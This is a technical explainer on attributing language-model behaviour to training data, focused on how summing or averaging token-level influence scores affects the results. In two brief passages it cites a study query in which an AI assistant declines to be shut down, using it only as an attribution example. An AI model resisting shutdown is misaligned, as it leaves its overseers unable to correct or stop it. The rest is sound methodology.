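# Token-level and sequence-level data attribution: does the unit of aggregation change the findings?

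## How model behavior is traced to training data, and where tokens are averaged

Data attribution traces a trained machine-learning model's behavior back to the training examples responsible for it. For a language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, the behavior might be a factual answer or a toxic remark, and the examples are passages from a collection that can hold hundreds of millions of them. Developers use attribution to choose training data, filter out harmful examples and look for the evidence behind a model's factual claims.

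Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, break the task into three choices: which behavior to explain, which units of training data to credit, and how to measure influence. The units can be as small as a word fragment or as large as a whole dataset. They find that the vast majority of the literature credits individual examples. For a language model, an example is usually a document or passage, though the model learns from much smaller pieces.

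### Tokens, losses and gradients

A language model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training runs the model over real text and, at each position, adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. The error at each position, called the token loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01.

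A sequence is a run of tokens treated as one training example. Its loss is commonly the sum of its token losses:

$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a sequence of $T$ tokens and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts.

The gradient of a loss, $\nabla L$, lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a sequence's gradient is its token gradients added together.

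Suppose the model takes one such step on a training sequence $z$. What happens to its loss on some other text $q$? Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, give the first-order answer, with $\eta$ for the size of the step:

$$L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a positive product means the step on $z$ also lowers the loss on $q$, while a negative product means the step raises that loss. The approximation is accurate when steps are small. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss.

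### The influence function

Researchers who trace a model's behavior to its training data usually want to know what the model would do if a training example had been absent or had carried a different weight, which is not quite the same as the effect of one training step. The model output being traced is the query, and the estimated effect of a training example on it is the influence score. Retraining the model once for every example would answer the question directly, but Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) rules that out as prohibitively expensive.

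The influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates the answer from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. In its classical form it reads

$$I(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta)$$

Here $z_m$ is a training sequence and $f$ is the quantity to explain. For Grosse and colleagues, $f$ is the log-probability of a completion (the model's answer) given a prompt. The query gradient $\nabla f$ lists how $f$ changes with each parameter, and the training gradient $\nabla L(z_m,\theta)$ does the same for the loss on $z_m$. The $\top$ transposes the query gradient so that the product is a single number. The formula has a minus sign because training moves against the gradient of the loss. A positive score therefore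 means that more weight on $z_m$ would make the completion more probable.

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, and it describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. Adding an example shifts the parameters until the gradient from the rest of the data balances the gradient from that example. The inverse $H^{-1}$ shrinks the training gradient in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a small shift is enough there, and enlarges it in nearly flat directions, where the parameters would move much further.

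The derivation gives $z_m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and computes how fast the best parameters shift as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero. In a training set of $N$ examples, $\epsilon = 1/N$ corresponds to adding a copy of $z_m$ and $\epsilon = -1/N$ to removing it. To first order the two effects are equal and opposite, so one score estimates both.

All this assumes that training ended at a unique optimum, which large networks do not reach. For these networks, Grosse and colleagues explain, the formula approximates how the parameters would shift if $z_m$ gained weight while a penalty kept both the parameters and the model's outputs close to their current values. They checked their scores against this local quantity and left open how well it matches the training effects people care about. An influence score for a large language model therefore approximates a quantity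 that is itself a substitute for retraining.

### The methods that recur

The simplest method leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the query and training gradients at one checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters. TracIn, from Garima and colleagues, sums these products over several checkpoints, weighting each by the step size at that stage of training. Skipping most of the checkpoints makes it practical, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this may reduce accuracy. TracIn also measures something slightly different from the influence function, since it divides the fall in the query's loss during training among the training examples. The difference matters when a document has near-copies, because deleting one copy probably changes nothing, even if the copies together taught the model a great deal.

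TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as if it were linear in its parameters near the end of training. It compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers by random projection, builds a substitute for the Hessian from the compressed gradients, and averages over several trained models. The EK-FAC approximation let Grosse and colleagues work with models of up to 52 billion parameters. It handles each layer separately and describes the layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, which makes the computation feasible.

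*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which combines several of these ideas. TrackStar rescales each gradient entry by its typical size, projects the result, corrects for curvature and finally scales every gradient to length one. Chang and colleagues ran it over all 365 million passages of C4, a corpus of web text, for an 8-billion-parameter model. Scale has since become less of an obstacle, as the software library described in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can run several gradient methods on 110-billion-parameter models using four graphics processors.

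Unlike the other methods, BM25 doesn't use a model. It is a classical search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Researchers use it as a baseline.

### How researchers judge the scores

The most direct test of an attribution method is to remove the training examples it ranks highest for a query, retrain the model, and measure how much the behavior changes. If the method is good, removing them should weaken the behavior.

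Park and colleagues proposed a broader test, the linear datamodeling score. They train models on many random subsets of the data and predict each model's output on a query by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Their protocol used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each, for a total of 500 training runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, consider retraining on this scale infeasible for larger language models. Chang and colleagues use a substitute called tail-patching, which needs less computation. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure the change in the probability of the right answer.

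The other approach starts from documents known or presumed to be responsible and measures whether the method recovers them. For a factual query, these are typically the sentences that state the fact. Recall at 10, as Chang and colleagues use it, is the share of facts for which at least one such sentence appears in the top ten results. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over queries, of one divided by the position of the first correct sentence, so a perfect score is 1.

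These tests can disagree, and on factual questions they have. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on short abstracts and tried to identify which ones had taught it particular facts. BM25 reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. When they retrained the model without the abstracts TRAK ranked highest, accuracy on the queries fell by 34%. It fell by 10% without BM25's top-ranked abstracts, and by only 12% without the abstracts labeled as stating the facts.

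Chang and colleagues found the same reversal with their 8-billion-parameter model and 19.6 million candidate sentences:

| Source of the sentences | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability of the right answer after one training step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | correct by definition | +0.52% |

Tail-patching probably favors gradient methods somewhat, since it measures the effect of a gradient step, which is roughly what those methods are built to predict. Removal and retraining is further from what TRAK computes, and its results agree in direction with those from tail-patching, though they come from a small model and are averaged over just 50 queries.

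A model might not have learned a fact from the sentence that states it. Park and colleagues suggest that a model can combine two facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It might also pick up a pattern of wording, so that a sentence about Bulgarians helps with a question about Koreans. Chang and colleagues add that many influential passages merely strengthen a general expectation, such as that the answer to a question about a language is "English". A recall test counts all of these cases as errors.

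Word-matching has an advantage when the correct documents repeat the query's words, so Jiao and colleagues paraphrased text in their benchmark to remove the overlap. They compared methods on data selection, toxicity filtering and factual attribution, and none did best on all three. A claim that scoring by token beats scoring by document, or the reverse, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

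### Three places where tokens become one number

Pooling means summing or averaging token quantities into one number for a sequence. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss on token $t$ of a training document, and $q_s$ for the gradient of the loss on token $s$ of the query's completion. The influence function then becomes

$$I = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} q_s^{\top} H^{-1} g_t$$

Without the Hessian, this is the plain dot product, which Liu and colleagues also expand into a sum over pairs of token positions. A 500-token document and a 20-token answer give 10,000 terms, and most methods report only their total, the pooled score.

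The sum over $t$ pools the tokens of the training document. Chang and colleagues, for example, add the gradients of every token in a passage before making any comparison. Without that sum, each token in the document would have its own score, although a token's gradient also carries information from the surrounding text.

The sum over $s$ pools the query. Chang and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues count only the completion, not the prompt, but a completion can still contain a lot. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, an AI assistant takes five sentences to decline to be shut down. A training passage that makes "That is unfortunate news" more likely is credited in the same way as one that makes the refusal more likely.

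The last place where tokens are grouped is the training objective, which enters through $H$. Each training update combines the gradients of many tokens. Chang and colleagues' model, for example, took each step on a batch of 1,024 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. This grouping also affects estimates of the curvature. If the token gradients in a sequence were independent, the average square of their sum would grow in proportion to the number of tokens $T$, and if they were identical it would grow with $T^2$. Real text lies somewhere between, and Grosse and colleagues expect its position to differ between, say, grammar and topic. Their version of EK-FAC fits its two small matrices as though tokens were independent, then corrects the scale with gradients summed over the whole sequence.

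Summing and averaging over tokens differ in their effects on the query, the training documents and the training objective. For a single query, averaging over the completion divides every document's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Averaging over each training document can change the ranking, because documents differ in length. TrackStar scales each document's gradient to unit norm, which cancels the division by length, but the gradient still mixes the document's tokens. In the training objective, averaging within each document first gives a token in a short document more weight than one in a long document, whereas averaging over all the tokens in a batch weights them equally. Grosse and colleagues note that training losses are often means, but they use the sum because their curvature approximation depends on it.

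At least one choice about where to average tokens has had a large effect on results. TRAK multiplies each example's score by one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A text has a different probability at every token, and TRAK uses their average. Chang and colleagues found that using this average, instead of applying the factor token by token, cut the mean reciprocal rank from 0.122 to 0.001. They also noticed long, repetitive and nearly irrelevant passages among TrackStar's top results. They suspected that many faint similarities had added up over each passage, but did not test this.

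A total over thousands of token pairs can be small even when a few of the pairs matter a great deal, or large even when no single pair does. When does pooling hide a real relationship between a training document and a model's behavior, when does it create a spurious one, and when is it harmless?

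## What summing and averaging do to an influence score

Behind every pooled score is a table, with a row for each token of the training document and a column for each token of the query. Each cell estimates how much training on one document token lowers the loss on one query token:

$$m_{ts} = q_s^{\top} H^{-1} g_t$$

As before, $g_t$ and $q_s$ are the gradients of the two token losses, and $H$ is the Hessian. The pooled score is the sum of all the cells, or their mean if the document and query losses are means over tokens. Because multiplication distributes over addition, this holds exactly for any score that is a plain product of two gradients, including TracIn and the influence function with a fixed $H$.

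### What is in the table

In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, a token's gradient combines two lists of numbers. One is the layer's input at that position, $a$, and the other is the error signal that comes back to the layer during training, $e$. Liu and colleagues use this to write each layer's contribution to a cell, without the Hessian, as

$$(a_t\cdot a_s)\,(e_t\cdot e_s)$$

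The cell is large only when the two positions have related inputs and related errors.

Some software fills in this table to compute a pooled score and then discards it. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes one such shortcut, the "ghost dot-product", which builds one table of input similarities and one of error similarities, multiplies them cell by cell, and adds the results. For two 512-token sequences, the two tables hold about 524,000 numbers, while the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs holds 16.8 million. The tables grow with the square of the sequence length, though, so adding the gradients first becomes more efficient for long sequences.

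Adding across a row gives the token score, the influence of one training token on the whole query. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a per-token score from EK-FAC measures the same thing. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) averages each row over the tokens of a validation set, which gives every token in a training response a single value. If the query's answer is one token long, the table has one column and all the pooling is over the document's tokens.

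Kreer and colleagues compute the whole table differently. They sample many slightly altered copies of a model and record the loss on every token in each copy. If two token losses tend to rise and fall together, training on one token should lower the loss on the other, so they base influence on the covariance of the two losses. Covariances add up over tokens just as dot products do. Kreer and colleagues compared averaging the token losses first with computing every token pair and then averaging the table. Both gave the same linear datamodeling score on a 14-million-parameter model, but averaging first was orders of magnitude faster. A token table is therefore worth computing only if the researcher does something with it other than take the plain average.

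### One strong token among many

A hypothetical document has 200 tokens, one of which scores 10 for a query about some fact. The scores of the other 199 are noise, meaning influence unrelated to that fact, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

Averaging over the document reduces the signal to $10/200 = 0.05$, while the noise in that average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{199}/200$, or about 0.07. The signal was ten standard deviations out at the token level but is less than one standard deviation out at the document level. Among 1,000 pure-noise documents of the same length, about 310 would rank above this one by chance. Summing instead of averaging would not change the ranking, since it multiplies both signal and noise by 200.

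This dilution gets worse as documents get longer. The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 divided by the square root of the number of tokens, so the same token would put a 25-token document two standard deviations above zero and a 2,000-token document about 0.2.

Top-k pooling averages only the $k$ highest token scores. With $k = 10$, the invented document scores about 2.9, from the one strong token and the nine highest noise tokens. A document of pure noise scores about 2.0, because the ten highest of 200 random numbers are all well above zero. These top-ten averages vary little across noise documents, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the invented document now scores nearly five standard deviations above the noise average. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, report dilution in fine-tuned models and use top-k pooling to counter it.

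### Cancellation and reversed signs

A pooled score of zero can result from two strong effects that cancel out. If one cell is +4, another is −4 and the rest are 0 (again, invented numbers), the total is the same as for a document with no influence.

Whether this cancellation matters depends on where the two cells are. If they share a column, one document token makes an answer token more likely and another makes it less likely. Training on the whole document then leaves that answer token about as likely as before, so zero is the right score for someone deciding whether to delete the document, but it would mislead someone who could delete a single sentence. If the cells share a row, one document token makes part of the answer more likely and another part less likely. Both changes would happen, but they would cancel out in the pooled score.

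Liu and colleagues give a real example in which the rest of a paragraph outweighs its strongest token. The query was a sentence ending in the name of the band that recorded the album *South of Heaven*, and the training passage discussed the album's tempo and reception. Under the plain dot product, the first token of "Slayer", the correct answer, scored highest in the passage, at 3.6 times the next-highest score. But the pooled score was −82, which on its face means the passage made the right answer less likely.

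Correcting for curvature changed the pooled score from negative to positive, both with EK-FAC and with its simpler predecessor, K-FAC. The same token led by a factor of 7.3 under EK-FAC and 35.7 under K-FAC. So the missing Hessian was at least part of the problem. Liu and colleagues chose this one passage as an illustration, so it can't show how often pooled scores go wrong in this way.

A total can also have the opposite sign from the relationship of interest. In this invented table, each document token corresponds to the query token with the same number. The two might be, for example, the same word in the same role.

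| | Query token 1 | Query token 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document token 1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Document token 2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Column total | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Training on each word makes the corresponding word in the query less likely, yet the pooled score is +2. Ordinary gradients can produce such a table, for example (−1, 2) and (2, −1) for the document and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the query. Token scores also hide the problem. Both rows total +1, so coloring the document's tokens by influence would show both as helpful.

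In longer texts, the crossed pairs also far outnumber the matched ones. Two passages of 20 corresponding tokens each have 20 matched pairs and 380 crossed pairs, so an average of +0.053 over the crossed pairs is enough to cancel −1 on every matched pair.

### A similarity that one shared token creates

Attribution methods often replace the dot product of two gradients with their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the gradients' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for selecting training data, uses cosines so that long answers do not dominate because of the size of their gradients. Even with this correction, a high cosine can be misleading.

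Suppose two invented documents share a heading and differ in content, with one token for each:

| | Heading token | Content token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Document B | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 1) |

The dot product of the two sums is 9 and each sum has length $\sqrt{10}$, so the pooled cosine is 0.9. All of this similarity comes from the heading. The content tokens are orthogonal, so a small training step on one would have no effect on the other.

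The 0.9 correctly reflects that the two updates move the model in nearly the same direction, but it is a poor guide to what the model learns from each document. B has an influence of 1 on a query that depends only on B's content, with gradient (0, 0, 1), while A has an influence of 0. Length and formatting can have similar effects in real data.

Averaging the token cosines does not give the pooled cosine. The four token pairs have cosines of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Averaging the token dot products does give the dot product of the two mean gradients, which here is 2.25.

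The difference comes from the division. The squared length of a document's summed gradient is

$$\Big\|\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_t\sum_u g_t\cdot g_u$$

which depends on how the document's own tokens relate to each other. None of those products appears in the table between the two documents. Computing the pooled cosine from token products therefore takes three tables: one between the documents and one within each. Here the totals are 9, 10 and 10, and $9/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.9$.

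Dividing each token's dot product by the length of the whole document's gradient gives shares that add up to the cosine. But the shares are no longer independent, because changing one token's gradient changes that length and so rescales all the other shares. Yu and colleagues compute token scores for the dot product but not for the cosine version.

Correlations behave like cosines. Kreer and colleagues often divide their covariances by the standard deviations of the two losses, because tokens or documents whose losses vary a lot can otherwise dominate. The standard deviation of a document's total loss depends on whether its token losses rise and fall together, and a table of correlations between two documents doesn't contain that information. In the heading example, if each coordinate stands for a separate, equally variable source of change in the losses, the two documents' losses have a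 correlation of 0.9 and the content tokens' losses have a correlation of zero.

### When averaging brings out a weak signal

Despite the problems above, pooling may be useful when influence is spread across many tokens. A document's language, subject or tone, for example, might affect the model a little at nearly every position.

In another invented document of 200 tokens, each token has a signal of 0.25 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. No single token can be distinguished from noise. About 4% of the tokens will score above 2, compared with 2.3% in a document of pure noise. The average over the document is 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, which puts it 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

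Top-k pooling does badly here because it discards 95% of the evidence. The ten highest scores average about 2.3, compared with 2.0 for pure noise. The two invented documents thus call for opposite treatment:

| Invented 200-token document | Mean of all tokens | Mean of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One token scores 10, the rest are noise | 0.7 | about 4.8 |
| Every token has a signal of 0.25 plus noise | 3.5 | about 1.4 |

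*Figures are standard deviations above a document of pure noise.*

The 3.5 depends on the noise being independent from token to token. If every pair of noise terms has a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average over $T$ tokens is

$$\frac{1 + (T-1)\rho}{T}$$

A correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation of the average from 0.07 to 0.23, so the document's average falls from 3.5 standard deviations above zero to about 1.1. The noise in real text is probably correlated, especially where gradients reflect a passage's topic, as Grosse and colleagues expect. So a high average could come from many small pieces of evidence, or from one irrelevant property of the document that affects every token.

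### Correlations over areas and over persons

Social scientists have studied a closely related problem. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used 1930 United States census data on some 97 million people aged ten and over to compare correlations across individuals with correlations across the areas where they lived.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Nine census divisions | 48 states | Individuals |
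|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | +0.118 |

The first relationship is much weaker among individuals than among areas, and the second changes sign. In Robinson's data, about 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. Yet areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy. That can happen if immigrants tend to live where the native-born are more literate.

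The ecological fallacy is inferring a relationship among individuals from one among groups. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who credit Selvin with naming it in 1958 and point to a 1939 article by E. L. Thorndike on the same problem.

Robinson explains the gap by noting that the percentages of immigrants and of illiterate people in a state are the totals along the edges of a two-by-two table, and many different sets of cells fit the same totals. The same is true of influence. A table with +0.5 in all four cells has the same row totals, column totals and grand total as the sign-reversal table above, but every matched pair helps in one table and hurts in the other.

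The census figures also get more extreme as the areas get larger. Robinson's formula for the correlation over areas, $r_e$, helps to explain why:

$$r_e = \frac{r - r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation over all individuals and $r_w$ is the average correlation within areas. The terms $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of the variance in the two properties that lie between areas. When people in the same area differ almost as much as people in general, these shares are small, and dividing by them inflates the result.

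The same can happen with documents in place of areas and tokens in place of people. In another invented example, two measurements of each token share a component that is constant within a document and has a variance of 0.05. Each measurement also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The correlation over tokens is $0.05/1.05$, or about 0.05. Averaging over 200 tokens per document reduces the noise variance to 0.005 but doesn't change the shared component, so the correlation over documents is $0.05/0.055$, or about 0.91.

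The same arithmetic made the weak signal visible. The 0.91 is accurate for documents, and a researcher who wants to know whether two properties go together across documents should use it. But it is a fallacy to conclude from it that the two measurements are closely related token by token.

The analogy is limited because Robinson compared correlations, which can differ between the two levels even when every number is correct. A pooled dot product is the total of its table, so it can't be inconsistent with the table in that way, but it is still a mistake to infer the individual cells from the total.

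Harvard Medical School describes a reanalysis by public-health researchers who accepted Robinson's calculations but warned against relying on individual-level data alone. People's circumstances depend partly on where they live. Similarly, a token's gradient depends on the text around it, so a token's score also reflects the document it appears in.

### When pooling hides, creates or clarifies a relationship

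Pooling does no harm when the question is about the whole document and the whole query. For example, a developer who wants to know whether removing a document would raise the total loss on an answer needs to estimate the sum of all the entries in the table, including those that cancel each other out.

Problems begin when the question is narrower, such as whether a document taught the model a particular fact. Suppose $m$ of a document's $T$ tokens each carry a signal of $a$, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The pooled score then stands

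$$\frac{m\,a}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

standard deviations above zero. In a 200-token document with $a = \sigma = 1$, about 42 tokens must carry the signal for the pooled score to reach three standard deviations. A single token, on the other hand, must beat the highest of the noise tokens, which for 200 of them is about 2.7 on average. Pooling hides a relationship when the responsible tokens are few compared with $\sqrt{T}$, even if they are individually strong, or when their effects have opposite signs. It clarifies one when the effects are weak, widespread and mostly of the same sign, provided the noise is close to independent.

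Pooling creates an apparent relationship when something irrelevant dominates the total. The source might be a few shared tokens with large gradients, such as those in the heading, or a slight positive bias across thousands of crossed pairs. Adding more tokens won't average these effects away, because they are not random.

Researchers rarely know in advance which case they face, but they can narrow it down by comparing a document's mean score with its top-k score. If the mean is ordinary and the top-k score is very high, the influence is probably concentrated in a few places. A high mean with an ordinary top-k score is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either real influence spread across the document or an irrelevant property found throughout the text. Comparing the document with others of the same length, format and topic can help to tell these apart.

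## What a token's influence score measures

A model predicts each token in a training document from the text before it, then reads that token as context for the text after it. "The influence of a token" can therefore mean several things. Grosse and colleagues define three token scores, which can highlight different words in the same passage.

### Splitting the gradient by position

Their main score relies on a property of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models: it applies the same weights at every position in the text. A layer's training gradient is therefore a sum with one term per position. Putting that sum into the influence function gives

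$$I \approx \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} q_\ell^{\top}\,(\hat G_\ell+\lambda\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1}\, r_{\ell,t}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the gradient of the query's loss in layer $\ell$, $r_{\ell,t}$ is the part of that layer's training gradient that comes from position $t$, and $\hat G_\ell$ is the EK-FAC estimate of the layer's curvature. Adding $\lambda\,\mathrm{Id}$, a small multiple of the identity matrix, keeps the inverse from becoming very large where the loss is almost flat. Summing the scores over layers gives one score per position, and summing them over positions gives one per layer.

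The split by position is exact, but the split by layer works only because EK-FAC handles each layer separately. Grosse and colleagues also computed gradients only for the layers that process each position separately, and treated attention, which moves information between positions, as fixed.

A position's term is not the gradient of one token's loss, which is what $g_t$ meant in the earlier sections. Attention lets the computation at one position feed into the prediction of every later token, so the errors on all those tokens send a signal back to it. In this invented example, both the rows and the columns belong to the training passage, and each cell is a contribution to the influence on one query:

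| Computation at | Loss on "hydrogen" | Loss on "and" | Loss on "oxygen" | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| "hydrogen" | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "and" | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Target score | 5 | 0 | 6 | 11 |

Some cells are empty because a later position can't affect an earlier prediction. The most influential token is "of" if we add across the rows and "oxygen" if we add down the columns. Both sets of scores add up to 11, so we can't use the document's total to decide which is right.

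The position score is also offset by one token, so a reader who doesn't know this will credit the wrong word. Grosse and colleagues show a heatmap for the prompt "The first President of the United States was", which the model completes with "George Washington". An influential training passage begins "President George Washington proclaimed". If the passage is influential because it teaches the model to predict "George", the heatmap highlights "President", the position where the model makes that prediction and where the weight update occurs.

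### Erasing a token as a target or as an input

The other two scores are based on how the final parameters would differ if one token had been missing from the training update. Each token is both a target and an input, so Grosse and colleagues erase it from each role separately.

To erase a token as a target, they remove its loss from the training objective and leave the text alone. The model still reads the word but no longer learns to predict it. The resulting score is the column total in the table above. Computing it doesn't require a separate gradient for every token, because the calculation can run in the opposite direction. They nudge the model toward the query and record how much more probable each training token becomes:

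$$\frac{\log p_{\theta'}(z_t\mid z_{<t})-\log p_{\theta}(z_t\mid z_{<t})}{\alpha},\qquad \theta'=\theta+\alpha\,G^{-1}\nabla\log p(\text{query})$$

Here $z_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, $G$ is the curvature matrix and $\alpha$ is a small number. One pass through the document with each set of parameters scores all its tokens. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a similar score, the difference in each training token's log-probability between updated models. Because it takes the absolute value, the score shows where a document matters but not whether it helps.

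Erasing a token as an input is harder to define, and Grosse and colleagues say they could not find a satisfying formulation. They define it as setting the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, to zero. But a zero embedding still occupies a position, and zero embeddings probably never occurred in training. In practice, they estimate the effect from a derivative, which measures how the document's influence changes as the embedding shrinks slightly. These scores need not add up to the document's influence, because the network's output isn't a sum over its inputs.

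They compared all three on the query "Water is composed of", completed with "hydrogen and oxygen". The most influential passage for their 52-billion-parameter model contains almost the same sentence.

| Score | What changes | Adds up to the document's score? | Word it picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position | Weight update at one position | Yes | "of" |
| Erased as target | Loss on one token | Yes | "hydrogen" |
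| Erased as input | Embedding of one token | Not in general | "water" |

All three are reasonable, because the model predicts "hydrogen" at "of", and that prediction depends on "water", which establishes the topic. But the offset doesn't explain every difference. For the query in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down, an influential story describes a man dying of thirst in front of a snake. The position score highlights words such as "he" and "well", while target erasure highlights "monster" and "anything to drink". Grosse and colleagues suggest that erasure scores may be better at finding the exact tokens, but they show only these two examples and use the position score for most of their heatmaps.

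### Why a token score is not the effect of deleting the token

Deleting a word from a training document removes its loss and its role as context for later words, and shifts those words one position earlier. None of the three scores measures all of these effects.

The position score is the furthest from measuring the effect of removing a token. The layer's input at a position contains information from earlier tokens, and the error signal there contains information from later targets. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a model that gathers the content of a passage into its punctuation marks. A period could then receive a high score for the content of the preceding clause, even though some word in that clause would make more difference if removed.

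Some evidence suggests that models do this. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that zeroed a layer's activations at almost every position while GPT-2, an early language model, answered questions. In layers 7 to 11, performance stayed high as long as the activations at periods and question marks were left intact, and it collapsed when only those were zeroed. The pattern was much weaker in the other two models. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but never both sufficient and necessary.

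Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, removed commas, articles and other common words from the text itself, and scores on two benchmarks fell, even when they removed only tokens judged irrelevant. Both experiments concern how a trained model processes a prompt, so they make the punctuation problem plausible but don't show how often it distorts influence scores.

A low score can also be misleading. The error signal at the output shrinks as the predicted probability approaches 1, so a token that the model already predicts confidently has a small gradient. Yu, Wang and colleagues found that useful tokens can score low for this reason.

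The signs of token influences are even harder to interpret. Grosse and colleagues warn that they have learned little from whether a single token's influence is positive or negative. One reason may be that the update from each position is only part of a joint adjustment, in which one term can overshoot and another can correct it. Kreer and colleagues say that the sign of their measure, the covariance between token losses, has a clear interpretation. They attribute the differences between their measure and EK-FAC heatmaps to the methods' different definitions.

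### Do token scores assume that tokens are independent?

Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) argue in *Correcting Influence* that splitting influence by token implicitly assumes that the tokens in a training example are independent. Words in real text are highly correlated, so a token's score mixes its own effect with those of the words around it. They conclude that the estimates are unreliable.

The split itself does not assume that tokens are independent. Token gradients add up however closely related the tokens are. Two tokens with identical gradients receive identical scores, which still add up correctly. The derivation of the influence function doesn't need independent tokens either, since the small extra weight can be applied to the loss on one token as well as to the loss on a document. The target score therefore has a causal meaning, within the usual limits of influence functions. It estimates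 what would happen if the model were not trained to predict this token here, with everything else in the text unchanged.

Grosse and colleagues assume that tokens are independent when they fit the curvature, and they acknowledge that their later correction can miss some of the correlation between tokens. An error in the curvature would distort document scores as well as token scores, so it's no reason to prefer pooling.

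The objection applies much more strongly to the way people read heatmaps. The gradient for "hydrogen" depends on the words before it, "Water is composed of", but highlighting "hydrogen" suggests that the word would have the same effect in any sentence. If two words almost always occur together, the score of one can't show what the model would have learned from it without the other.

### Scoring features instead of tokens

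Yu, Ghosal and Gan instead compute influence for features inside the model. They insert a sparse autoencoder in the middle of a fine-tuned model and hold everything before it fixed. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. A feature's influence is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the training gradient's contribution to the query changes with that activation. To color the text, they multiply each feature's influence by how strongly each token activates that feature.

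The features are less correlated than the words. On a set of science questions, 98.7% of feature pairs from an autoencoder with 16,384 features had a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value, compared with 64.9% for the text embeddings. But the influence experiments on those questions used an autoencoder with 2,048 features to keep the computation manageable, and 75.4% of its feature pairs were below that threshold.

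They tested the scores by switching features off while the model answered questions. For one placement of the autoencoder in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the 10 most influential features changed 38% of the answers, removing 50 changed 65%, and removing 100 changed 96%. Removing the same number of features chosen by activation strength, frequency or chance changed fewer answers. Keeping only the most influential features also preserved more answers than keeping only features chosen by the other methods.

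These results are good evidence that the model uses the features to answer, but they aren't evidence about training data, because Yu, Ghosal and Gan removed no training examples or tokens and retrained no models. They also didn't compare their method directly with standard attribution methods. They acknowledge that their heatmaps are projections from the feature scores, and that this can blur together correlated tokens that activate the same feature. Projecting the scores back onto tokens therefore reintroduces the problem they set out to solve.

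### Do the effects of single tokens add up?

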